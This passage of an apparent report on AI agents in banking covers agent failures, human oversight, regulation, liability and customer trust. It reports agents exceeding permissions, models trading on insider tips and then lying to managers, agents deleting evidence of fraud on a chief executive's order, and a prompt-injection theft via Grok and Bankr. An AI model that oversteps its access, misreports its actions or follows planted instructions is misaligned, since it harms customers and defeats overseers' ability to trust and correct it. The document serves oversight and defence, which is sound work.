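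Agents at AI companies also exceeded their permitted scope in 2026. American Banker's *AI agents are going rogue. Here’s what banks can do about it* includes a case at Alibaba and one in which a Meta executive found her agent deleting her email inbox. An agent may use any permission it has, even when its owner knows a great deal about AI, but a bank can give an agent far fewer permissions than that executive did. An agent that closes alerts needs to read case files and mark cases as closed or escalated, and it can't delete anything if none of its tools can. A bank loses this protection if it connects the agent to staff email and the payment system to make it more useful.

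### The insider-trading experiment

An agent that has used forbidden means may also give a false account of them. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues tested this with GPT-4, which is now long out of date. The model played an investment manager under pressure to perform at a fictional firm. It received an insider tip, had the chance to trade, and later had to report the trade to its manager, but nobody told it to lie.

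GPT-4 traded on the tip and then kept it out of its report. How often it made the trade depended heavily on its instructions, which ranged from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging such trades. Shkolnikov (2026) gives these details in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* but disputes that the experiment shows an intention to deceive.

Shkolnikov imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and deny it, although nothing in the program aims to mislead anyone. GPT-4 also chose its words partly at random, and the prompt supplied its role and its goal. However, in Shkolnikov's own experiments with two families of models, a model's preference for a false answer could depend on what the recipient already knew, which coin tosses can't explain.

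A false report does a bank the same harm whatever caused it, so the cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the role and goal in the prompt led the agent to report falsely, better instructions might be enough to prevent it.

Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, repeated the experiment on seven newer models that anyone can download, from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. The agent managed a portfolio and saw a public recommendation to hold a share, along with private news of a coming merger. The researchers tried four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and five kinds of pressure. They ran each combination 100 times per model, for a total of 14,000 single-agent runs. They also tested teams of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a trade, and the third decided and wrote the report.

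| Share of all runs | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the private news | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Also hid this in the report and when questioned | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Among the runs with a forbidden trade, single agents kept up the deception in about 88% and teams in about 91%. Working in a team made the trade much more common but hardly changed how often the agents concealed it afterwards. Teams may make the trade more often because the last agent treats another agent's recommendation as legitimate grounds for it. Many firms build systems from several agents, and in Han's loan experiments, adding agents also changed the decisions.

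In one run, the manager asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had known about the merger. In its private reasoning, the model noted that it had used inside information and decided to deny it. It then told the manager that its algorithms had spotted strong potential in the company. The manager could have learned the truth from the log of the model's reasoning.

Teams told to act ethically still sustained the deception in 80% of runs when the scenario threatened the organisation's survival. Training reduced this rate to 3%. Onyame and colleagues trained a small model from each model family on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading, and then trained that family's models to respond more like it.

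The experiment shows that a reassuring reply to a manager's question is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. But its rates don't predict how often a bank's agent would break the law, because none of the seven models is among today's strongest, few banks would tell an agent to be ruthless, and every run used a variation of the same scenario.

#### Covering up for someone else

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested 16 models, including some of the leading commercial ones of January 2026. Each model played an agent that monitored staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm and was told to protect profits and obey the chief executive. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud and that the chief executive had then injured him. The chief executive asked the agent to delete the employee's messages.

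The agents deleted the evidence in 105 of 160 runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 deleted it all ten times, but the newer GPT-5.2 refused all ten times and tried to get help for the employee. Google's Gemini 3 Pro deleted it nine times out of ten, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did so every time, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer. The test measures whether agents obey a criminal order more than whether they conceal their own actions, and some models may have recognised it as a test.

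Agents can also misreport what they did without any apparent plan to do so. In the loan tests described earlier, a model rarely mentioned an applicant's religion even when religion had changed the decision. Whatever the reason for a false report, a bank should establish what an agent did from the order and payment systems' own records, which the agent can't write.

### Why outsiders can redirect an agent

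An ordinary payment program keeps its commands separate from the data it processes. If a supplier writes a strange sentence in the reference field of an invoice, the program normally just stores it. A language model receives the firm's instructions, the customer's request and the contents of the invoice as one stream of text. It usually uses context to tell them apart, but nothing guarantees that it will, so text in the invoice can work as an instruction.

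This is most dangerous when an agent reads text from outsiders and can move money without a person's approval. Taking away either the outside text or the power to pay removes most of the danger, but many financial jobs depend on outside text. A lending agent has to read what applicants submit. An anti-money-laundering agent has to read the explanations and documents that suspected criminals provide, and they have the strongest reason to tamper with them.

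In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 142 academic papers, technical documents and reports to survey the security of agents that hold money or payment credentials and carry out transactions without approval for each one. They group the threats into five areas: the agent itself, payment authorisation, trust between agents, market manipulation and compliance with the law.

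Its most useful contribution is tracing how a fault in one part of a system causes harm in another. For each pair of parts, Mao and colleagues asked whether an attacker who had compromised the first could do damage in the second without triggering the second's defences. For example, an attacker might plant text that changes an agent's reasoning and leads it to order a payment. The payment network would check the agent's credentials, which are genuine, and send the money, with no way to detect that the attacker chose the recipient.

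Mao and colleagues found 12 such routes but say some are more speculative because there is less direct evidence for them. They focus on cryptocurrency and online payment systems, where transfers are often irreversible. A bank can sometimes delay or recall a payment, so the same attack may cost it less.

#### The Bankr cases

The best-documented theft of this kind happened in May 2026. Bankr is a service that trades and transfers cryptocurrency in response to plain-language messages. According to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте*, Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including that of xAI's chatbot Grok. Grok could therefore move money without anyone at xAI having to decide that it should.

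An attacker published a post that led Grok to write a transfer request in a public reply. Bankr's agent treated the reply as an instruction and sent tokens worth about $200,000 to a stranger's wallet. Bankr's developer said that 80% of the money had come back.

Bankr had once blocked its agent from acting on Grok's replies for this reason, but left the block out of the latest version. Ordinary change control, of the kind Knight Capital lacked, could have prevented the theft, though it would not have fixed the underlying weakness of language models.

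Two weeks later an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets, and some users reported losses of up to $150,000. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that the founder of the security firm SlowMist blamed manipulation of the agents, while one victim believed the attacker had obtained his private keys some other way. If the victim was right, the agents did not cause the theft. Bankr promised to repay everyone.

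### Why US banks shut out their customers' agents

In October 2026 several large US financial firms moved to block or limit customers' outside AI agents. A customer gives an assistant, such as Meta's Muse, the password to a bank account, and the assistant logs in as the customer. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) describes what four firms did.

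| Firm | Policy on outside agents | What it still permits or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | They may not act inside customers' accounts | Read-only data through approved services |
| Citigroup | They may not log in or make transactions | Limited read-only data through approved services |
| Charles Schwab | It blocks unauthorised agents | Planned connections that can't move money |
| Wells Fargo | No outright block | Use at the customer's own risk, under terms effective from 24 November |

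Morgan Stanley also blocked outside agents, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that Bank of America restricted them, and that its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank was working with AI providers to make sure a human authorises money leaving an account.

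The security argument for the restrictions is sound. An agent with the customer's password looks like the customer, so the bank can't give it a lower spending limit or keep a separate record of what it did. If a planted instruction leads it to pay a thief, the bank sees a normal login and a normal payment. None of this applies to an agent the bank runs itself, because the bank can give it its own identity, limits and log. The restrictions therefore aren't evidence that banks have found their own agents untrustworthy.

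There is little evidence of harm. The news site Axios reported that some outside agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users, but it didn't establish that anyone lost money, according to Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts*. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the number of blocked attempts at his firm was in the "tens and twenties" each week, as IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports.

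Banks also have a commercial reason to block an agent that works perfectly. The National Law Review reports that US checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while alternatives pay between 3.3% and 5%. At those rates, $10,000 earns $10 a year in a checking account and $330 to $500 elsewhere. An agent that moved everyone's spare cash to those alternatives would benefit customers but could cost banks $47 billion a year, by one estimate.

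Read-only access is a reasonable compromise, since an agent that can't make payments can't be tricked into making them, but it can still leak information. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that in October an agent called Grok Bot exposed a chief executive's bank balances and spending in his company's Slack after several agents had shared one cloud computer.

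The broker Robinhood gives agents separate accounts with limits and a kill switch but leaves the risk with the customer, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. A manipulated agent could lose the money in that account but couldn't reach the customer's other savings.

### What improves with better models

Plain errors should become rarer as models get better at reading documents and doing arithmetic. But a firm that sees fewer errors will be tempted to raise the agent's limits, which can increase the expected loss. If an agent makes a bad payment once in 1,000 attempts and can lose at most $500 each time, the expected loss is at most 50 cents per payment. If a better model errs once in 10,000 attempts but can lose up to $50,000 each time, the maximum expected loss rises to $5 per payment.

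Better models may also understand more of what their owners would object to, but they can find more ways to reach a goal, including some that nobody thought to forbid. The results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest that their behavior depends on training as well as capability. Misreporting probably depends on both too. Training can make false reports much rarer, but a more capable model can write more convincing ones, and a firm is less likely to notice them if it has removed the person who used to check each decision.

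Manipulation is the failure that depends most on how much authority an agent has, because attackers choose their targets. Few criminals would spend a month trying to trick an agent that can pay out €500, but many would for €500,000. A bank that runs an agent safely for a year with a low limit therefore learns much more about how often the agent misreads invoices than about how well it would resist the attackers that a higher limit attracts.

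## Can people supervise these agents, and who answers for their errors?

The usual safeguard against all these failures is a person who checks the agent's work. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a year and gets 2% of them wrong, and a reviewer who sees each decision before it takes effect catches 60% of the mistakes. The reviewer stops 120 of the 200 wrong decisions, leaving 80, so the error rate falls to 0.8%.

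This calculation leaves out the correct decisions that the reviewer overrules. If the reviewer rejects just 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, that adds 98 new mistakes, for a total of 178. The bank has then paid for 10,000 reviews and removed 22 errors. If the agent's error rate is e, and the reviewer catches a share c of the mistakes but overrules a share f of the correct decisions, the total number of errors falls only if

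c × e > f × (1 − e)

With the figures above, the reviewer makes things worse once f exceeds about 1.2%. For a better agent that errs only 0.2% of the time, the limit drops to about 0.12%, and few people are that careful.

Some errors are worse than others, though. Delaying a genuine payment for an hour does far less harm than sending €500,000 to a thief, so a bank could sensibly accept 98 delays to stop 120 bad payments. That argument is harder to make for loans, where a reviewer who overturns a sound approval does the same harm as an agent that wrongly refuses.

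### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

The 60% is made up, and a real reviewer may do much worse because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to about 20% and 46%.

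Experience helped, but even the experts got most of those scans wrong. They could see the whole scan, whereas a bank investigator who reads an agent's summary of a customer's file may never see the payment that the agent overlooked.

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching cluttered images for an object missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained it, but 30% of the time when only 1% did. Reading loan files is a different task, but a reviewer who has approved 200 sound decisions in a row probably also checks the next one less carefully. If so, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as the agent improves. Suppose the agent's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5% and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 30%. For every 10,000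 decisions, uncaught errors would fall from 80 to 35, but the reviewer would catch only 15 errors, down from 120.

The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. It combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

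Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was more accurate to begin with. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task seem to be better at telling when to trust the AI. Adding a weaker human reviewer to a stronger agent tends to make the average decision worse.

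These experiments predate today's agents, and most counted every mistake equally. A bank may accept slightly worse average performance to avoid one ruinous payment. The meta-analysis is therefore a much stronger argument against having people check thousands of routine decisions than against having them approve a few very large ones.

#### People overseeing lending advice

Experiments on lending have found the same difficulty. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people recruited online to predict whether borrowers would repay, with the help of a statistical risk score. The score made their predictions more accurate. But participants couldn't judge the accuracy of the score or of their own predictions, and they didn't rely on the score more when it performed better.

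Green and Chen's *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021) reports a later experiment with 2,140 people, some of whom decided on government loans for home improvements. Seeing a risk score made them more cautious about risk in general, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. The score changed how they weighed the chance of default against the benefit of the loan, although it was only supposed to inform them. If an agent's file notes emphasize risk, an underwriter may refuse more people even though every note is accurate.

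Those participants were members of the public. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI system or a discriminatory one. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice. In interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests first and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system.

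A lender that relies on underwriters to catch bias has a serious problem, because an underwriter sees one applicant at a time and a single refusal rarely looks discriminatory. The bias becomes visible only when somebody compares hundreds of decisions, as an audit does.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

| Form of supervision | What it catches best | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
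| Approval of every action | Obvious errors, before they do harm | Plausible errors, and patterns across cases | Staff time and delay |
| Approval above a threshold | Large or unusual errors | Many small errors, and large actions that the agent splits up | Some staff time |
| Live watching with power to stop | Sudden changes in what the agent does | Single errors that look normal | Constant attention, and disruption after a false alarm |
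| Later audit | Bias and repeated errors | Nothing in particular, but it comes after the harm | Little staff time, plus the cost of repairs |

#### Approving everything

If an agent took 50,000 actions a day, approving them would take about 110 people, even at one minute each. This is the practical basis for Breeden's view that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is unrealistic. She added that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed. Reuters interpreted her speech as a possible change of direction, after years in which the Bank of England had insisted that existing frameworks were enough (Seers, 2026).

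Breeden is right that people cannot approve every action an agent takes, but that is no reason to remove them from decisions that are few and serious. Most of an agent's actions are searches and calculations that nobody needs to approve. A lender that refuses 50 mortgages a day can easily have a person look at each refusal.

A firm can also have people approve rules instead of individual cases. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a large bank whose systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. An agent proposes new detection rules, analysts approve each rule before it goes live, and ordinary software applies it. The agent has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier. The bank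 supplied these figures, and losses might have fallen anyway. Still, the arrangement uses human attention well, because analysts can test a proposed rule on last month's payments before approving it.

#### Approving above a threshold

Suppose the 10,000 decisions are payments, and the largest 500 account for 80% of the money. If errors are equally common in payments of every size, a reviewer who checks only those 500 prevents 80% of the loss that checking all of them would prevent, with 5% of the work. Checking fewer payments also leaves the reviewer time to call the recipient.

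A threshold encourages splitting payments, as the $10,000 reporting rule does. An agent told to pay a €30,000 invoice promptly might send four payments of €7,500 to stay below a €10,000 limit, and a thief who has taken control of the agent certainly would. The bank therefore has to add up everything the agent sends to one recipient over a day or a week.

Amounts are also a poor guide to harm in lending and anti-money-laundering work. Refusing a €5,000 loan may hurt the applicant more than refusing a €50,000 one, and a launderer can move large sums in small payments. The threshold for human approval in these areas has to depend on the kind of action, for example by requiring approval for every refusal. Letting the agent ask for help whenever its confidence is low would have worked badly in the Alpha Arena trading contest, where the models' stated confidence seemed unrelated to their results.

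#### Watching and stopping

A supervisor watching an agent live can notice that it has begun sending ten times as many payments as usual, but the money lost by then depends on how fast the agent pays and how fast the supervisor reacts. If the agent can send 100 payments a minute of up to €1,000 each, and the supervisor needs five minutes to notice a problem and use the kill switch, up to €500,000 will have gone. Limiting the agent to ten payments a minute cuts that to €50,000, even if the supervisor reacts no faster. Reacting can take much longer than five minutes, as it did at Knight Capital, where staff took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading system.

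Attention also fades during long periods of watching. In Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, people watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps and missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports a warning from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The FSB's draft guidance on AI said an agent might stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to step in quickly.

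Stopping an agent can do damage too. If it has sold euros and not yet bought the dollars it needs, a sudden halt leaves the firm exposed to the exchange rate. Somebody then has to finish the trade by hand, and Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people less practised at the work they must take over in an emergency.

#### Auditing afterwards

Auditing decisions after they are made works well when the firm can reverse them. A lender can still offer a loan it wrongly refused last week, and a bank can reopen an alert. The auditor can also judge the case before seeing what the agent decided, which removes most of the automation bias. If the agent errs 2% of the time, a random sample of 500 decisions should contain about ten mistakes, enough to notice if most of them involve, say, self-employed applicants. Audits help much less with instant payments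 to strangers, because the bank usually can't recover the money by the time it finds the mistake.

Whichever form a firm chooses, it can measure how well its reviewers catch errors. Airport security software tests screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays, and a bank could likewise put known mistakes into the review queue. If a reviewer catches 60 out of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%, and the bank can use that estimate in the calculation at the start. Planted mistakes may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but they test only for the kinds of error the bank has thought of.

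### Can one AI system watch another?

An agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. The Asian Banker reports that the FSB's draft therefore suggested having AI systems monitor agents and alert people when something looks wrong. Some securities regulators are experimenting with the same idea, which their international body, IOSCO, calls "AI as a judge".

Suppose a monitor checks the same 10,000 decisions, catches 90% of the 200 errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct decisions. It sends a person 670 cases, 180 of them real errors. That is about 7% of the original workload, and more than a quarter of the cases contain an error, compared with one in fifty before. This should help with the attention problem. The reviewer of all 10,000 decisions caught 120 errors. To match that, this person has to spot two-thirds of the 180, which seems achievable with so much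 more time for each case.

The calculation assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent of the agent's, which is unlikely if both run on the same model. If half of the agent's errors come from a flaw they share, the monitor misses all 100 of those and catches 90 of the other 100, which leaves 110 errors instead of 20. A second monitor of the same kind would reduce the total only to 101.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models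 acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. So buying the monitor from a different vendor helps less than one might expect, and may help even less as models improve.

It is more useful to give the monitor different information from what the agent receives. If an invoice contains a planted instruction, a monitor that reads the invoice may follow it too. A monitor that receives only the recipient, the amount and the customer's payment history does not receive the instruction, and it may detect that the customer has never paid this company before. A statistical model or a fixed rule can do this check, and neither is trained on the same text as the agent. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) makes a similar point about testing, that comparing two systems helps most when they use different data or methods.

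Someone still has to decide what the monitor should look for and what happens when it raises an alarm. The FSB holds that firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable, even where machines do most of the monitoring.

### What the Financial Stability Board recommends

The FSB published its draft on 10 June 2026 and its final guidance on 15 October. The guidance isn't binding. The draft contained 12 practices, which firms are supposed to apply more strictly where they are large or the use of AI is risky:

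- Practices 1 to 4 concern the whole firm. The board sets the direction, and the firm sets up policies for managing AI risk, says who is responsible for what, and keeps its skills up to date.
- Practices 5 to 10 concern each use of AI. The firm assesses how important and risky the use is, selects a suitable system, looks after the data, considers how far it can explain the results, tests performance, and arranges human oversight.
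- Practices 11 and 12 concern cyber risks and outside suppliers.

The tenth practice matters most here. The FSB considers oversight meaningful if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Many approval steps would fail on incentive alone. If a bank pays its reviewers by the number of cases they clear, they lose money when they spend an hour questioning one decision. The FSB suggests rewarding the quality of their decisions instead, and investigating reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends. A reviewer who never disagrees may have an excellent agent or may have stopped reading, and the bank could quickly find out which by using the planted mistakes described above.

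The draft was most specific about agents that handle money. For these, the FSB suggested:

- approval by one or two people for transactions above a certain value;
- no direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment;
- a record of every transaction, along with the main steps that led to it;
- a list of actions that the agent may never take, or may take only with approval;
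- limits on which data, systems and other agents it can reach, until the firm is confident that it can use them safely.

Some of these measures don't combine well. If a person has to carry out every payment, a value threshold adds little except a second signature. The measures make more sense as options to choose from, which is how the FSB presents them. It gave no figure for the threshold, which is reasonable because €10,000 is a large payment for a household and a trivial one for an investment bank.

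The final version is stricter about agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses, and wants clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. Risk-based triggers are better than triggers based on value alone because they can cover decisions to refuse a loan or close an alert.

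The FSB also replaced its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" with a warning that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This is a good change. A manager who trusts an employee after a year of good work relies on that person's character staying much the same, but an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or instructions, as the FSB notes in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

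### Who answers for the agent inside a firm

An agent can't pay compensation or lose its job. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, and the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but a bank would be unlikely to succeed with the same defence.

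The UK also holds individuals responsible. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a financial firm must name the senior manager responsible for each main part of its business. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the manager in charge of that activity, but it must prove that the manager failed to take steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. Managers who delegate work must also take reasonable steps to choose an appropriate person and oversee them. Regulators wrote that rule with human subordinates in mind, but a manager who delegates to an agent should expect much the same questions about why it seemed fit for the job and who was checking on it.

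Sheldon Mills (2026) reviewed these arrangements for the FCA in *AI and the future of retail financial services* and concluded that the regime still applies. Mills reports that no firm asked to change the regime's model of accountability, but firms did ask how to comply as they automate more. Mills thinks the regime works well while people remain in control of decisions, but comes under strain as they become approvers and then observers. Accountability becomes harder to trace when models change over time and firms depend on outside providers.

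For example, a lender's agent might wrongly refuse 300 borrowers after its vendor updates the model. The head of lending chose to use the agent, the technology chief approved the vendor, the vendor changed the model, and an underwriter signed each refusal, so each can blame another. Naming one responsible manager in advance prevents the worst of this blame-shifting, but only if that manager can stop the agent and is told about the update. Mills recommends guidance on how accountability should work as firms delegate more to agents, and the FCA's board and executives will decide whether to act on that recommendation.

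American rules are less clear, because the regulators' revised guidance on model risk doesn't cover agents. The 2011 version it replaced relied on "effective challenge", meaning that informed people who had not built a model should look for its weaknesses and be able to get it changed. A bank now has detailed guidance for a credit scorecard but no equivalent for an agent that does a similar job with far more discretion. Banks must still operate safely and obey lending and anti-money-laundering law, and under the regulators' 2023 guidance on suppliers, using an outside company doesn't reduce a bank's responsibility. But a bank has to guess what an examiner will consider adequate, and the sensible guess is that effective challenge applies to agents as well.

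### Is it fair to blame a manager for what nobody could have seen?

Neither a manager nor the vendor can predict what a language model will do with every document, so holding somebody responsible for its errors may look like choosing a scapegoat. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

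The complaint is justified for junior reviewers. If a bank gives an underwriter far more cases than she can read and disciplines her for missing one, it is punishing her for its own staffing decision. Blaming her is equally unfair if she can see only the agent's summary.

The excuse that an error was unforeseeable is much weaker for senior managers. They can foresee that an agent will misread some invoices, even if they may not be able to foresee which ones. The FSB has now told every bank that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, so "we didn't expect it" is no longer much of an excuse. Managers can prepare for errors without predicting each one, by capping payments, testing the agent after each update and making sure that somebody can switch it off.

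A British case shows how regulators apply this to technology that a manager doesn't understand in detail. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved 5.2 million customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' safety, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for relying on a supplier's assurance that it was ready without checking this well enough. The regulator didn't expect him to have found the faults himself. A manager who accepts a vendor's word that its agent is safe would be in a similar position.

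Some failures will still surprise a manager who has taken every reasonable precaution. UK regulators are supposed to judge managers by what a competent person would have done at the time, so that manager should not be punished. The customer can be compensated anyway, because a firm can owe money even if none of its staff is to blame. The firm profits from the agent and can insure against its mistakes, while the customer can do little about them.

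The problem is harder in anti-money-laundering and lending, where a manager can't rely on a simple cap and needs evidence that the agent decides well. Without that evidence, the reasonable step is to withhold the agent's authority to decide, and a manager who grants it anyway can't fairly complain that the errors were impossible to see.

### When a customer's own agent makes the mistake

All this assumes the agent belongs to the firm. Suppose instead that a customer tells her own AI assistant to buy a standard-class train ticket, and it buys a first-class one for £200 more or pays a fake ticket site. The railway, the bank, the AI company or the customer could plausibly bear the loss.

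Under payment law, who bears the loss depends mainly on whether the customer authorised the payment. In the UK, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next working day, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, though it can deduct up to £35 in some cases. A customer who tells an AI assistant to buy a ticket may also have given it permission to pay. If it buys something other than a standard fare, the bank could argue that she agreed to whatever it bought, while she could argue that she agreed only to a standard fare.

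American law has a similar difficulty. The rules on electronic transfers don't treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave someone else the means to make it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Congress was thinking of relatives and employees, and it is unsettled whether the same reasoning applies to software. If it does, a customer who gives an AI assistant her password may have no right to a refund.

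Fraud also makes it harder to decide who answers for an agent's errors. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse up to £85,000 to most people whom fraudsters trick into sending bank transfers. The rules were written for cases where the fraudster deceives a person, and they don't clearly cover cases where the fraudster deceives a customer's AI assistant without the customer noticing.

Breeden lists consent, disputes and liability among the biggest open issues in payments by agents, and the UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should change. Mills observes that existing payment frameworks assume a human approves each payment. The FSB's guidance doesn't settle the matter either. Responding to the draft, Foveal Risk Advisory objected that the practice on human oversight covers only how a firm monitors its own agents, not customers' payment rights when an agent acts.

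One workable solution builds on Mills's proposal that customers give their agents limited permissions that they can withdraw. A customer might tell her bank that her agent may spend up to £80 on train tickets this week. If the bank lets through £280, it should refund her, because it could have checked the limit. If the agent buys a £75 ticket for the wrong day, the bank had no way to know, so the claim should go to the company that supplied the agent. The customer would bear the loss if she had typed the wrong date herself.

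This only works if the bank can tell the agent from the customer, which it can't do while agents log in with customers' passwords. It also requires AI companies to accept liability for mistakes within the limits, which they have little reason to do voluntarily. Until lawmakers settle who pays, banks have a good reason to block outside agents, even ones that work well, and customers who use them may have to cover the losses from their mistakes.

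## How large is the trust gap, and is the distrust justified?

Surveys show that most customers are wary of AI agents, and they have good reason to be while nobody knows who will pay for the agents' mistakes. The trust gap is the difference between how willing people are to use AI for information or advice and how willing they are to let it act. Firms should help people get over their distrust if it is a prejudice, but if it is a sensible response to a lack of evidence and protection, persuading people to trust agents would put their money at risk.

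### What people in the UK would accept

The most detailed figures come from the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, a survey that the consultancy Yonder ran for the Mills Review in April 2026. Yonder showed 5,026 adults with bank accounts three versions of an imaginary service:

- AI reviews the customer's accounts and recommends what to do. 36% would definitely or probably use this.
- AI can also act, but asks permission each time. 30% would use it.
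- AI acts by itself under rules the customer has set, then reports what it did. 20% would use it.

The gap between advice and action is therefore 16 percentage points. However, 52% said they wouldn't use even the version that only recommends, so much of the resistance has little to do with autonomy. Autonomy is also bounded in the last version, since the customer sets the rules. The FCA says the 20% represents 11 million adults, but only a fifth of them, about 2 million, said they would definitely use it.

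Everyone saw the three versions in the same order. Some people who rejected the autonomous version might have accepted it if they hadn't just seen one that requires permission to act.

Willingness to take advice from AI also varied by task, from 24% for moving money between accounts to 46% for managing insurance. Willingness to let AI act autonomously varied less, staying between 16% and 24% across all five tasks, so many people may have been expressing a general feeling about autonomous AI instead of judging each task.

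Their most common concerns were misuse of their data (68%), being left unprotected if something went wrong (67%) and too much power for a few large companies (65%). Costly mistakes worried 62%. In one of the focus groups that Mills describes, a participant asked, "If it does something and it cost me loads of money, am I protected?" The participant was asking about compensation, which a more accurate model wouldn't provide.

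### Why other surveys range from 9% to 44%

Surveys elsewhere differ widely on the share of people who would let an agent act. The highest figure in the table appears in PaymentsJournal and comes from Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts. The lowest comes from the consultancy Accenture, as reported in TechRadar's *Are we finally starting to trust agents?* The table also includes figures from Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) and PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Money Prompt*.

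| Source | Who ran it | Sample | What people would accept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaymentsJournal | Plaid, which sells financial data services | US consumers | An agent that executes trades by itself | 44% |
| Consumer Reports | A consumer group | 4,073 US adults, 2025 | An agent that moves money between accounts to avoid fees, without asking each time | 32% |
| PYMNTS Intelligence | A payments research firm | US consumers, July to September 2026 | AI that manages their money directly | 16% |
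| EY | A consultancy that advises firms on AI | 18,152 people in 23 markets | Autonomous AI for investment decisions, in preference to an AI assistant or no AI | 14% |
| TechRadar | Accenture, which also advises firms on AI | Over 25,000 people in 16 countries | An agent that shops and pays without approval | 9% |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the spread. EY made people choose between autonomous AI, an assistant and no AI, so anyone who would accept an autonomous agent but slightly preferred an assistant counted against autonomy. Plaid asked whether people would trust an agent, which is easier to agree to than handing over an account. Plaid would also gain if more people connected agents to their accounts.

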